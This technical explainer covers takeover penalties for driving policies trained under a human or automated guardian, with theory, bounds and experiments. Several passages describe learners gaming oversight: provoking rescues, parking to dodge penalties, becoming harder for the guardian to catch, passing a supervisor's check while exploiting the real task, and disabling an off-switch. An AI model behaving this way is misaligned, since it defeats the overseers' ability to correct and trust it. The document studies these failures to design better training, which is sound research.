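# Takeover penalties in driving policies trained under a guardian

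## What a guardian, a takeover and a takeover penalty are

A driving-school car usually has a second set of pedals on the instructor's side. The instructor watches the student drive, and brakes or takes the wheel when the student is about to hit something. This lets students practise in real traffic long before they can drive there safely. It also lets a careless student rely on the instructor's reflexes, which may not become apparent until the student drives alone.

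A driving policy is a program, now usually a neural network, that turns the car's sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. The policy in training is the *learner*, and it must eventually drive without help. The *guardian* watches the learner and can replace its actions. It can be a person with a steering wheel, a second policy that already drives well, or a set of rules about distances and lanes. A *takeover* is a period in which the car executes the guardian's actions instead of the learner's. Many papers use the term "intervention" instead.

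Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, start from the same picture of student and instructor, but point out that a learner can collect high reward under supervision because the guardian keeps rescuing the car, and then fail to finish the route by itself. They and several later groups address this with a *takeover penalty*, which is any training signal that makes actions followed by a takeover less attractive to the learner. It is not obvious that this works, or how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the learner still gains from being rescued, and if it is too large, the learner may do almost anything to avoid a takeover, including not driving.

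### The guarded training loop

Training proceeds in short time steps. At each step the learner receives a description of the situation and proposes an action. A *switch rule*, which may be a formula or just a person's judgement, accepts the proposal or replaces it. Write $a_L$ for the learner's action, $a_G$ for the guardian's, and $I$ for an indicator that equals 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The car then executes

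$$\hat a = (1-I)\,a_L + I\,a_G .$$

The car moves, a new situation arises, and the loop repeats. The *takeover onset* is the first step at which $I$ goes from 0 to 1.

Switch rules use different information. A human guardian mostly watches where the car is and where it is heading. Peng and colleagues' trained guardian instead checks the proposed action and allows it only if the guardian's own policy would choose it with at least a set probability.

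The *behaviour policy* is the mixture of learner and guardian that drives the car during training. It drives better than the learner alone, and most of the difficulties of guarded training come from this gap. During a takeover, what happens next results from the guardian's action, so nobody observes what the learner's rejected action would have done.

Training programs also differ in what they keep from each step. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) puts executed actions from both drivers into one store and marks the human ones. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) saves both the learner's proposal and the human's replacement during a takeover, so that training can compare the two. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes HIL-SERL, a robotics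 system, as copying corrections into two stores, one for demonstrations and one for ordinary experience.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of these methods belong to reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The *state* $s$ is the situation at one time step: the car's speed and heading, say, and the distances to nearby vehicles. The *action* $a$ is the steering and acceleration command. The *reward* $r$ is the score for that step, for example the metres driven towards the destination. The learner tries to maximise the total of present and future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

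$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value.

The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted total that a policy can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and carries on as usual afterwards. A network that estimates it is a *critic*. The usual way to train a critic is *temporal-difference learning*, which compares two estimates of the same quantity, the second made one step later with one real reward in it:

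$$\delta = r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')) - Q(s,a).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy $\pi$ would take there. Training nudges $Q(s,a)$ to shrink $\delta$. Over many repetitions, the low value of a crash spreads back to the swerve before it, and to the late braking before the swerve.

The program stores a record $(s, a, r, s')$ of each step in a *replay buffer*, from which it repeatedly draws old records. *Off-policy* learning improves one policy using actions that a different policy chose. Guarded training requires off-policy learning because much of the data in the buffer comes from the guardian's driving.

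This is also how the learner can come to depend on the guardian. Suppose the learner steers towards the kerb, the guardian takes over, and the car continues down the road collecting reward. Being near the kerb then appears valuable in the records, because the guardian reliably takes over there. Li and colleagues say that the learned value belongs to the mixed behaviour policy and not to the learner. The value is therefore wrong once the guardian is removed.

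### Four places for a penalty

The plainest option is to subtract something from the reward. If $c$ equals 1 when a takeover occurs and 0 otherwise, the learner trains on

$$r' = r - \lambda c,$$

where $\lambda$ is the *penalty multiplier*, the weight on takeovers against task reward. Wu and colleagues shape a driving reward in this manner. *RLIF* (2023) takes the idea to its limit and drops the task reward altogether: the action that leads to a takeover earns a negative reward, and the learner has nothing else to optimise. Where a task reward remains, the size of $\lambda$ matters a great deal. If each step of progress earns 1 and a takeover costs 0.5, then a takeover that keeps the car going for even a few more steps is a bargain, and the learner should be expected to take it.

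Someone who doesn't know the right price can fix a quantity instead. Expert-guided policy optimization, the 2021 method of Peng and colleagues, sets a limit $C$ on the discounted number of takeover steps per episode and lets the multiplier find its own level:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t - \lambda\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t - C\Big)\Big].$$

While takeovers exceed the limit, $\lambda$ rises and each takeover is penalised more heavily. Once they drop below it, $\lambda$ falls again. The designer still has to choose the limit, but it is easier to decide how many takeovers are tolerable than how many metres of progress one takeover is worth.

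A third design keeps separate books. A *takeover critic* predicts the future takeover cost of an action, in the same way that an ordinary critic predicts future reward:

$$Q^{\text{int}}(s,a) = c + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\text{int}}(s',a')\big].$$

The learner is then trained to choose actions with a high ordinary value and a low $Q^{\text{int}}$. Because the critic estimates future takeovers, an action that leads to one several steps later receives part of the penalty. Li and colleagues subtract the takeover critic's output from the value that the learner maximises. The designs can also be combined, as in expert-guided policy optimization, which uses a takeover critic to enforce its limit.

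The remaining option uses no cost and instead assigns a low value directly to the rejected action. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains the critic towards $-1$ for the learner's rejected action and $+1$ for the human's replacement. Temporal-difference learning then spreads these labels to the rest of the data. The result is a *proxy value*, a learned score for actions built from takeovers and demonstrations instead of a task reward. The method labels values rather than rewards because a reward update needs the next state, and a rejected action has none, since the car never executed it.

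### What studies measure, and the parked car

The *takeover rate* is the share of time steps in which the guardian is in control. If the guardian drives for 200 steps out of 1,000, the rate is 20 per cent, whether that was one long takeover or forty short ones. If the penalty applies only when a takeover begins, the learner is penalised once for the long takeover and forty times for the short ones. The learner can therefore reduce its total penalty without reducing the takeover rate, so a reader has to check which of these a paper reports.

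The success rate is the share of episodes in which the car reaches its destination. The rate that matters here comes from an *unguarded test*, in which the learner drives with no guardian present, preferably on roads it has not seen. The remaining measure is crashes, which papers often list as "cost" or "safety violation". Crashes must be counted in an unguarded test to describe the learner alone, because during training a guardian that reacts quickly can keep the count near zero even if the learner drives very badly. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), which trains a real vehicle under human supervision, reports human data and safety cost for training, and separately reports safety cost and success rate for testing.

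Measuring *reliance*, meaning how much the learner needs the guardian, therefore takes at least two numbers: takeovers while guarded, and the performance lost when the guardian leaves. One number is not enough because a car can avoid takeovers without learning to drive. Suppose each takeover carries a penalty of 1 and the guardian steps in only for danger. A car that never leaves its starting point never drifts towards a kerb, so it has no takeovers and no collisions, but its success rate in the unguarded test is also zero.

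This happened when Li and colleagues applied a constant penalty of 1 for human takeovers. In the test, the resulting policy stayed at its starting point and never reached a destination. They ran this variant only once because human time was scarce. Their explanation is that people react late, so the penalty often falls on an action that was already correcting the mistake, and the policy can't learn what good driving is. That seems plausible, though a single run can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that standing still incurred little penalty.

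Whether a parked car avoids takeovers depends on the guardian, since an impatient instructor would take the wheel and pull out. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives a general account of how much a learner can infer from takeovers. If the guardian steps in at every departure from a single best policy, only that policy avoids all takeovers, so avoiding takeovers is the same as solving the task. If the guardian blocks only one bad action in one bad state, a huge number of policies avoid takeovers, and many of them are useless. In the paper's example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander when it descends too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

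Much of the evidence on takeover penalties comes from two simulators, MetaDrive and CARLA. MetaDrive (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) is lightweight and trades photorealism for speed. It assembles endless road layouts from standard blocks or imports real maps, and it splits its scenes into training and test sets. CARLA (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) renders detailed towns with pedestrians and weather. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still describes CARLA as a standard platform.

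### Early work

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) combined blocking with penalties, using Atari games instead of cars. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame. When the program chose an action the person judged catastrophic, the person sent a safe action to the game instead and replaced the reward with a penalty. A classifier, the "Blocker", then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over from them. In Pong and Space Invaders, this prevented every catastrophe. In Road Runner, where the dangers were more varied, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001.

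Saunders and colleagues also tried the penalty without the blocking, which is the experiment most relevant to later work. In Pong and Road Runner they set the penalty well above the most that the program could earn in an episode, so that causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The programs still never stopped causing catastrophes entirely. In Pong, this was because the network forgot how to avoid them after a period of success and had to relearn by failing again. A very large penalty was not enough to make the program safe without the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues were not aiming for that, however, since the Blocker stayed in place permanently.

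A year later, in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on a real car. They rewarded the small electric vehicle for forward speed and ended the episode whenever the safety driver took over. There was no explicit penalty, but a takeover cut off all further reward, and the size of that loss depended on the discount factor. At their value of 0.9 and a steady speed, future reward is worth about ten time steps of driving, so that is roughly the most a takeover can remove. A stationary car earns no reward, so the policy gains nothing by parking. On a 250-metre stretch of road, their best version followed the lane from end to end without a takeover after 11 training episodes and 15 minutes of driving. A policy that drove straight ahead at constant speed needed 11 takeovers on the same road.

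The task was lane following on one short road. The researchers acknowledged that takeovers become rare as the car improves, which weakens the training signal, and that a learner might avoid hard manoeuvres, such as turning across traffic, to put off the next takeover. They also recognised that some takeovers are not the learner's fault. When the safety driver stepped in because somebody else wanted to use the road, an "undo" command restored the policy to its state before that episode.

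*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) used no penalty. Its method descends from DAgger, which at each step chooses at random, with weighted odds, whether the expert or the learner drives. People steer badly when control switches this way, so HG-DAgger lets the human expert decide when to take over and when to hand back. The program records only the expert's actions during takeovers and trains the learner to imitate them. The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In a test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and no road departures. DAgger had one of each, and plain imitation of the expert had one collision and six departures. The test was small, and the paper presents these figures as a hint that the method deserves further trials.

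This kind of learner receives no reward while the guardian drives, so training does not encourage it to provoke takeovers. Its need for takeovers still fell. In the last round of training, the expert supplied fewer corrections than planned because the learner was already avoiding unsafe situations. Good imitation therefore lowers the takeover rate without a penalty, and an experiment that credits the penalty for a drop has to include a run without one.

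## What theory says about dependence on the guardian and the size of the penalty

### Credit for the guardian's driving

A driving policy trained on reward and one trained on corrections can learn opposite behaviors in the same car with the same guardian, because the two training methods reinforce different behavior.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the learner to raise the total reward that the car collects, no matter who is driving at the time. Suppose that from some junction onwards the guardian would collect $V_G$ in reward, and the learner by itself only $V_L$. If a bad enough action makes the guardian take over for the rest of the trip, that action is worth $V_G$ to the learner, while driving on is worth $V_L$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per takeover and $n$ extra takeovers, provoking the guardian pays whenever

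$$V_G - V_L > \lambda n .$$

This can happen without the learner planning a deception. Early in training it swerves at random, the guardian takes over after some of the swerves and drives well, and the update rule makes those swerves more likely. The gain from provoking a takeover is also largest at this stage, when $V_L$ is close to zero. The gain disappears if the learner comes to drive as well as the guardian, but a learner that the guardian constantly rescues gets little practice.

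In their work on proxy value propagation (PVP), Peng and colleagues describe an extreme case, a preliminary experiment in which they gave a reward of +1 for every step under human control. The policy learned nothing, however much the human helped, because it could keep the human in control, and keep receiving the reward, by behaving badly all the time.

A learner that only imitates corrections instead minimises something like

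$$\sum_{t\,:\,I_t=1} \big\lVert a_L(s_t) - a_G(s_t)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

which adds up, over the takeover steps, the squared distance between the learner's proposal and the guardian's action. No reward appears in this sum, and neither does anything that happens after step $t$. Training can lower a term only by moving the proposal towards the guardian's own action in that state, which a consistent guardian would have accepted. So this learner gains nothing from a takeover. It can still cause plenty of them by imitating badly, and because the sum leaves out consequences, a small steering error that ends in a ditch counts the same as a harmless one of equal size.

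### The learning algorithm and the stored action

Not every reward-seeking algorithm responds to takeovers in the same way. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which ones do. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Their *modified-action* version adds $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that the car executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. With no guardian, this is simply $\pi(a\mid s)$. With a guardian whose policy is $\pi_G$, it becomes

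$$P_A(a\mid \pi,s) = \pi(a\mid s)\,\big(1-I(s,a)\big) + \pi_G(a\mid s)\,\rho(s),$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the probability that the learner proposes something the guardian rejects. Li and colleagues write their behaviour policy in this form. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws Langlois and Everitt's causal diagram to make it clear that the learner sees only the state when it decides, and not the override. Any dependence therefore comes from the training records rather than from the learner noticing, within the step, that help has arrived.

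Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms. Three train a critic and differ in which next action they use in the update. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, has two versions here because "the next action" can mean either the action the policy chose or the one the guardian replaced it with.

| Algorithm | Next action in the update | Effect of takeovers on the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The one with the highest estimated value | None |
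| Virtual Sarsa | One drawn from the learner's policy | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one the car executed | Accounts for later takeovers, but not for one at the current step |
| Evolution strategies | No critic; compares the total reward of whole policies | Accounts for all takeovers |

The proof for Q-learning is very short. The equation that defines its solution contains the reward, the movement between states and a maximum over actions, but not $P_A$, so the solution is the same as for an unguarded car. If the guardian steers the car away from the kerb and reward follows, Q-learning credits the reward to steering away, which the learner can do itself. Being near the kerb is then worth exactly as much as the best action there, and a rescue adds nothing. Empirical Sarsa, by contrast, includes the guardian's next action when estimating the learner's future reward. The learner can therefore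 come to favour places where the guardian drives well, although once there it doesn't choose an action in order to trigger the takeover. Earlier researchers had suspected that the guardian affects on-policy algorithms, which learn from their own policy's actions, but not off-policy ones. Virtual Sarsa disproves this because it is on-policy and still unaffected.

The results of a toy experiment agree with the table. The program chooses between a simulated task and the real one, and in either it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Exploiting the flaw earns 1 more reward than completing the task, and the real task earns 2 more than the simulated one. When the program enters the real task, a supervisor checks what the policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which reduces the program's reward by 3.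 In 100 training runs for each algorithm, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa always ended up choosing the real task and trying to exploit it, and the supervisor caught them. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which completes the simulated task properly and exploits the real one. So an algorithm that fully accounts for takeovers may learn to pass the supervisor's check rather than to complete the real task properly.

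Being unaffected by takeovers also has a drawback. In a second test, a bottle of whisky gives the program a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning drank the whisky because it did not account for the random moves, just as it did not account for supervision. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the bottle, but in another environment they learned to disable the supervisor's off switch.

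All of this assumes that the training record holds the executed action. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the record holds the learner's proposal instead, the override becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning accounts for it. Suppose that near the kerb the learner proposes "keep right", the guardian substitutes "brake and steer left", and the car then earns 10. The learner's own habit of easing left earns 6. If the program stores the executed action, it credits the 10 to braking and steering left, and the learner picks up a better manoeuvre. If it stores the proposal, it credits the 10 to "keep right", which then scores higher than easing left. Treating the override as part of the environment works only when the takeover depends on what the policy does in the current state. It can't represent a supervisor who judges the policy by its behaviour in other states, as in the toy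 experiment.

The takeover penalty should be assigned to the action the learner proposed, and the task reward to the action that was executed. If the program subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward of a takeover step and stores the result with the guardian's action, it penalizes the correction instead of the proposal that prompted it. Li and colleagues' method, human-AI copilot optimization (HACO), can assign them separately because it stores both actions and defines its penalty on the learner's.

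These results appear to conflict with the driving experiments. In both HACO and expert-guided policy optimization (EGPO), the 2021 method of Peng and colleagues, the policy trained without a takeover cost drove straight for the edge of the road. Both methods draw the next action from the learner's policy, much as Virtual Sarsa does, so one might expect no dependence on the guardian.

One possible reason is that the convergence theorems cover only critics that are tables, with one entry per state and action, and require the car to execute every action in every state over and over, which guardians exist to prevent. The data don't include what happens when the car keeps right at the kerb, so a neural critic has to extrapolate and may overestimate the value. Another possible reason is that both methods add a term to the critic's training that raises the value of the guardian's actions in states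 where it took over. Temporal-difference learning then passes that value back to the states and actions that led there, which makes the places where takeovers happen attractive. Both explanations seem plausible, and removing the takeover cost can't distinguish between them.

### How large a fixed penalty can be

Whichever algorithm is used, the penalty has to make driving without provoking takeovers the highest-scoring option. In an invented example, a learner that provokes takeovers earns 390 in task reward per episode with 100 takeovers, a learner that drives alone earns 300 with 10 unavoidable takeovers, and a parked car earns 0 with none. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per takeover, the three scores are $390-100\lambda$, $300-10\lambda$ and $0$.

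Driving beats provoking when

$$300 - 10\lambda > 390 - 100\lambda \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda > 1,$$

and it beats parking when

$$300 - 10\lambda > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \lambda < 30.$$

Any penalty between 1 and 30 gives the right answer, so a designer needs only a rough guess.

But these figures describe a learner that can already drive. A beginner that tries to drive honestly might earn 60 with 60 takeovers. This beats provoking only if $60-60\lambda > 390-100\lambda$, which means $\lambda > 8.25$. It beats parking only if $60-60\lambda > 0$, which means $\lambda < 1$, so no value of $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions.

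| Penalty per takeover | Provoking | Skilled driving | Beginner's driving | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 340 | 295 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | −110 | 250 | −240 | 0 |
| 40 | −3,610 | −100 | −2,340 | 0 |

Write $R_D$ and $N_D$ for the reward and takeovers of honest driving, and $R_P$ and $N_P$ for those of provoking. If honest driving has the lower reward and the fewer takeovers, as it does here, the workable range is

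$$\frac{R_P-R_D}{N_P-N_D} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{R_D}{N_D},$$

and a little algebra shows that the range is non-empty exactly when $R_D/N_D > R_P/N_P$. In other words, honest driving has to earn more reward per takeover than provoking does. Provoking earns 3.9 per takeover in the example. The skilled driver earns 30, and the beginner earns 1. A learner halfway there, with 200 in reward and 30 takeovers, earns about 6.7, and penalties between roughly 2.7 and 6.7 work for it.

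A beginner may still learn under a fixed penalty. Training makes small changes rather than choosing among three finished strategies, and a change that raises reward while lowering takeovers improves the score at any positive $\lambda$. But the arithmetic shows that the penalty alone gives the beginner no reason to stay with honest driving if it finds something easier. Something else has to keep it driving honestly early in training, and imitation of the guardian's corrections is an obvious candidate, since it rewards neither provoking nor parking.

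How the program counts takeovers matters as much as the price. Suppose that the provoking learner keeps the guardian in control for the entire episode and that the penalty applies only at the takeover onset. Provoking then costs a single $\lambda$ and scores $390-\lambda$, which beats $300-10\lambda$ for every $\lambda$ from zero upwards. Making the penalty larger only widens the gap. HACO charges its cost at the onset alone, so it relies on the human handing control back. (RLIF, which has no task reward, has no exchange rate to set, but it still needs a guardian who objects to parking.)

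### Penalties that adapt, and penalties that grade the error

For the skilled driver, EGPO's limit on takeovers has the same effect as a well-chosen penalty. A limit of 10 per episode rules out provoking takeovers, which leaves driving as the best remaining option. Using the limit doesn't require knowing that the right penalty lies between 1 and 30.

The limit must be chosen carefully, though, because a policy can mix strategies, such as driving normally on easy roads and provoking the guardian on hard ones. If the limit is 20, the skilled learner can have 10 more takeovers than it needs. The best mixture then provokes the guardian in one episode out of nine, earns 310 on average, and reaches the limit. The multiplier settles at 1, the bottom of the range. If the limit is 5, which is below the number of takeovers the learner can't avoid, its best option is to park in half of the episodes,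 for an average of 150, and the multiplier settles at 30. A badly chosen limit therefore brings back both original problems in a milder form.

A limit of 20 takeovers still leaves the beginner stuck. It does best by provoking a takeover in one episode out of five and parking in the other four, which scores 78 with 20 takeovers, while honest driving scores 60 with 60. The multiplier settles at 3.9, where provoking and parking tie at zero and the beginner's driving scores −174. Adapting the multiplier doesn't help this learner, because no penalty size makes driving its best option. The advantage of an adaptive multiplier is that it can change as the learner improves, so nobody has to retune it once some range of penalties works.

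Adaptation also brings a practical difficulty. The ordinary update adds each violation of the limit to the multiplier, which means that $\lambda$ keeps rising until takeovers have already fallen below the limit, and then it overshoots. Peng and colleagues found direct optimisation highly unstable in their attempts. They replaced it with a PID controller, the device that keeps a thermostat or a cruise control near its target:

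$$\lambda \leftarrow K_p\,\delta + K_i\!\int\!\delta\,di + K_d\,\frac{d\delta}{di},$$

where $\delta$ is the average number of takeover steps per episode minus the limit, $i$ counts training rounds, and the three $K$s are constants. The parts respond to the current excess, the accumulated excess and its rate of change. This steadies the search without altering where the workable prices lie.

A cost graded by the size of the error changes the range itself. HACO charges

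$$C(s,a_L) = 1 - \frac{a_L\cdot a_G}{\lVert a_L\rVert\,\lVert a_G\rVert},$$

which is 0 when the learner's and the human's actions point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they are opposite. Return to the beginner, and suppose that most of its 60 takeovers come when it is already correcting itself, so that they cost 0.1 each on average, while each deliberate provocation costs 1. Honest driving now scores $60-6\lambda$ and provoking still scores $390-100\lambda$. Driving is best for any $\lambda$ between about 3.5 and 10. Grading has opened a range where a flat cost left none, and it did so by forgiving the takeovers that the beginner hardly deserved.

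The repair depends on provocations being large errors. If the learner finds an action just bad enough to trigger the guardian, with an error of only 0.1, provoking scores $390-10\lambda$. Honest driving then beats provoking only if the penalty is above 82.5, and beats parking only if it is below 10, so again no penalty works. A strict switch rule makes it easier to provoke the guardian with such small errors.

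The cosine formula also has a weakness, because it measures the direction of an action but not its strength. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for throttle or brake. If the learner brakes at a tenth of full force while the human brakes at full force, the two actions have the same direction and the learner receives no penalty.

### A guarantee for the learner alone

So far the penalty has been a price that somebody must get right. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoid the pricing problem by deleting the reward that follows a takeover. Their method, SAILR, has a backup policy $\mu$ as guardian, and the switch rule works from an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the probability of ending in an unsafe state after action $a$. It compares the proposal with the backup's own choice,

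$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu),$$

and the backup takes over when this difference exceeds a threshold. The rule thus looks at how much more dangerous the proposal is than the backup's alternative. A car already skidding on ice is in danger whatever it does, and the rule doesn't hold that against the learner.

The learner trains on a *surrogate problem*, an altered version of the real one. The two are the same unless the rule rejects the learner's action. The backup then steers the real car to safety, but the learner's record shows a reward of −1 and a move to a state where nothing further happens. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains on these altered records, with no multiplier or separate constraint. Kendall and colleagues' small electric car learned in a similar way, since a takeover ended its episode.

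In this surrogate, provoking a takeover is the learner's worst action. Task rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so any other action is worth at least $-\gamma$, the value of earning nothing now and provoking a takeover one step later, which is still better than −1. A beginner still has an incentive to park, but a weaker one. A parked car scores 0, so driving is better than parking once it collects a discounted reward of about 1 before the first takeover.

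The result covers the policy $\hat\pi$ after the guardian has gone. Let $V$ be the discounted task reward, $\bar V$ the discounted probability of failure, and $\varepsilon$ the amount by which $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best possible score in the surrogate. Then for any comparison policy $\pi^*$,

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*) + \varepsilon, \qquad \bar V^{\hat\pi} \le \bar V^{\mu} + \varepsilon .$$

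$P_{\mathcal G}(\pi^*)$ is the probability that the switch rule would override $\pi^*$ at some point. Without the guardian, the learner is thus nearly as safe as the backup policy and earns nearly as much reward as any policy that the rule would never override. Intuitively, a policy that never triggers a takeover drives the same way with or without a guardian. The surrogate makes takeovers so unattractive that a near-optimal policy hardly ever triggers one, so removing the guardian changes little.

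The assumptions are fairly light. Unsafe states must be known in advance, be final (a crash ends the drive) and carry no reward. The backup must be safe with high probability from the starting point, though it needn't be safe everywhere or good at the task. But the switch rule must belong to an "admissible" class built from estimates like $\bar Q$, and a human who grabs the wheel on instinct provides no such estimate.

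The assumptions are easier to meet than the numerical conditions for a useful guarantee. With $\gamma=0.99$, the most that any policy can earn is $1/(1-\gamma)=100$, and the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ is 200. If the rule would override the ideal driver in 5 per cent of episodes, the bound allows the learner to fall 10 points short. At 50 per cent, it allows a shortfall of 100 points and so guarantees nothing about performance. An overprotective guardian weakens the bound because the learner can't find out that a blocked road was worth taking. The safety bound has a similar weakness, because $\varepsilon$ is measured on the same 100-point scale, while a probability can't exceed 1. If a policy falls one point short of the best surrogate score, $\varepsilon=1$ and the bound rules out nothing. There is usually no certificate of how far short a neural network falls. In simulated robotics tasks, Wagener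 and colleagues trained policies that could run safely without the guardian, with far fewer unsafe episodes in training than the comparison methods, so the approach may work better than its guarantee implies.

### Bounds on risk during training

EGPO, HACO and PVP also come with safety theorems. These bound how much can go wrong under the behaviour policy, while the guardian is present, and none of them covers the learner alone.

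For EGPO, let $\epsilon$ be the largest probability, in any state, that the guardian itself chooses an unsafe action, and let $\eta$ be the confidence level below which it rejects the learner's proposal. The expected discounted number of failures in training satisfies

$$\hat V \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac1\eta+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K'_\eta\right),$$

where $K'_\eta$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the guardian accepts in any state. The proof compares the behaviour policy with the guardian driving alone. Steps under the guardian's control contribute no difference on average, which leaves only the accepted proposals. Each of these is an action that the guardian would choose with a density of at least $\eta$. Since the guardian is rarely unsafe, only a small part of the accepted set can be, at most $\epsilon/\eta$ of it by area. A stricter guardian, with a higher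 $\eta$, gives a lower ceiling.

The proof allows $K'_\eta$ to be set to 1 because the learner can't propose an accepted action with probability above 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=0.05$, the bound is then $1\times(1+20+99)=120$. A car that failed at every step would score only 100, so the bound guarantees nothing when the guardian errs once in a hundred steps. With one error in a thousand, the bound drops to 12.

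HACO replaces the confidence level with $\kappa$, a limit on the unsafe actions that the human lets through. Li and colleagues print

$$V_{\pi_b} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\epsilon^2}{1-\gamma}K'\right].$$

The squared error is a mistake. The line before it in their proof reads

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\kappa+\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}K'\right],$$

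and collecting the terms gives $\gamma\epsilon K'/(1-\gamma)$ inside the bracket, with a plain $\epsilon$. Nothing supplies a second factor. The slip flatters the result a great deal. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=0.01$, $\kappa=0.001$ and $K'=1$, the printed formula gives 2.09, and the correct one gives 100.1, just above the worst possible score.

Another weakness of the EGPO and HACO proofs is that both treat the learner's action density as if it never exceeded 1, but it can when a policy concentrates on a narrow band of steering angles. In HACO, $\kappa$ is in effect the area of the unsafe actions that the human would miss. Even if this area is tiny, the learner may propose an action from inside it at every step, and the car then errs every time.

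PVP's bound is simpler and more useful:

$$S_{\pi_b} \le \frac{\kappa+\epsilon\psi}{1-\gamma}.$$

$S_{\pi_b}$ is the discounted number of actions that violate the human's intentions, $\kappa$ is the rate at which the learner's errors get past the guardian, $\epsilon$ is the guardian's error rate, and $\psi$ is the takeover rate. In the derivation, an error at any step comes either from the guardian, which drives with frequency $\psi$ and errs at rate $\epsilon$, or from the learner, whose errors get past the guardian at rate $\kappa$.

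Peng and colleagues' bound needs two corrections to hold. First, they state their assumptions as averages over the states that the human's own driving would visit, but the proof uses the states that the mixed driving visits, which differ because a learner gets the car into places where a competent human seldom goes. Second, the product $\epsilon\psi$ requires $\epsilon$ to be the guardian's error rate during takeovers, which are often emergencies.

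It also shows why a falling takeover rate is ambiguous. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\kappa=0.001$, cutting $\psi$ from 0.3 to 0.05 lowers the bound from 0.40 to 0.15. But if the takeover rate falls by the same amount partly because the learner has become harder to catch, and $\kappa$ rises to 0.004 as a result, the bound is 0.45, which is worse than at the start.

A takeover penalty could push in that direction, because it applies only when the guardian catches an error. The larger the penalty, the more the learner gains from an error that the guardian misses. Langlois and Everitt's evolution strategies found such a policy in the toy problem, but a driving learner could exploit the guardian's misses only if they followed some pattern.

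The same quantities put a rough ceiling on the learner's own mistakes. The guardian either misses an undesired proposal or takes over, so in the states that guarded driving visits, at most a share $\kappa+\psi$ of the learner's proposals can be undesired. With $\kappa$ at 0.001, cutting $\psi$ from 0.3 to 0.05 lowers that ceiling from 30.1 to 5.1 per cent of steps. At the same settings, the guarded car commits undesired actions in at most 0.15 per cent of steps, a 34th of the learner's 5.1 per cent. Once the guardian is gone, a single uncorrected mistake can carry the car into states that it never met in training, where the 5.1 per cent ceiling no longer holds.

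## Experiments with a trained driving policy as guardian

A trained policy is a convenient guardian for experiments because it doesn't tire, applies the same switch rule at every step, and can easily supervise multiple training runs. The central experiment with a trained guardian is the 2021 EGPO study by Peng and colleagues, in which the learner failed completely without the takeover penalty.

### How EGPO trains the learner

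Peng and colleagues first trained the guardian with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They used a multiplier on crashes, batches of 160,000 steps, doubled crash costs and extra penalties for dangerous actions. The resulting guardian is a stochastic policy, which draws its steering and throttle from a probability distribution that depends on the situation.

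The switch rule uses the same distribution. Write $\mathcal E(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the guardian would choose action $a$ in state $s$, and $\eta$ for a confidence level that the designer sets. The car executes

$$\hat a=\begin{cases} a_L & \text{if } \mathcal E(a_L\mid s)\ge \eta,\\ a_G\sim\mathcal E(\cdot\mid s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rule is checked at every step, so a takeover lasts as long as the learner keeps proposing actions to which the guardian assigns low probability. The rule doesn't use distances or collisions, so a learner loses control of the car for proposing a safe but unusual action, just as it does for steering at a wall.

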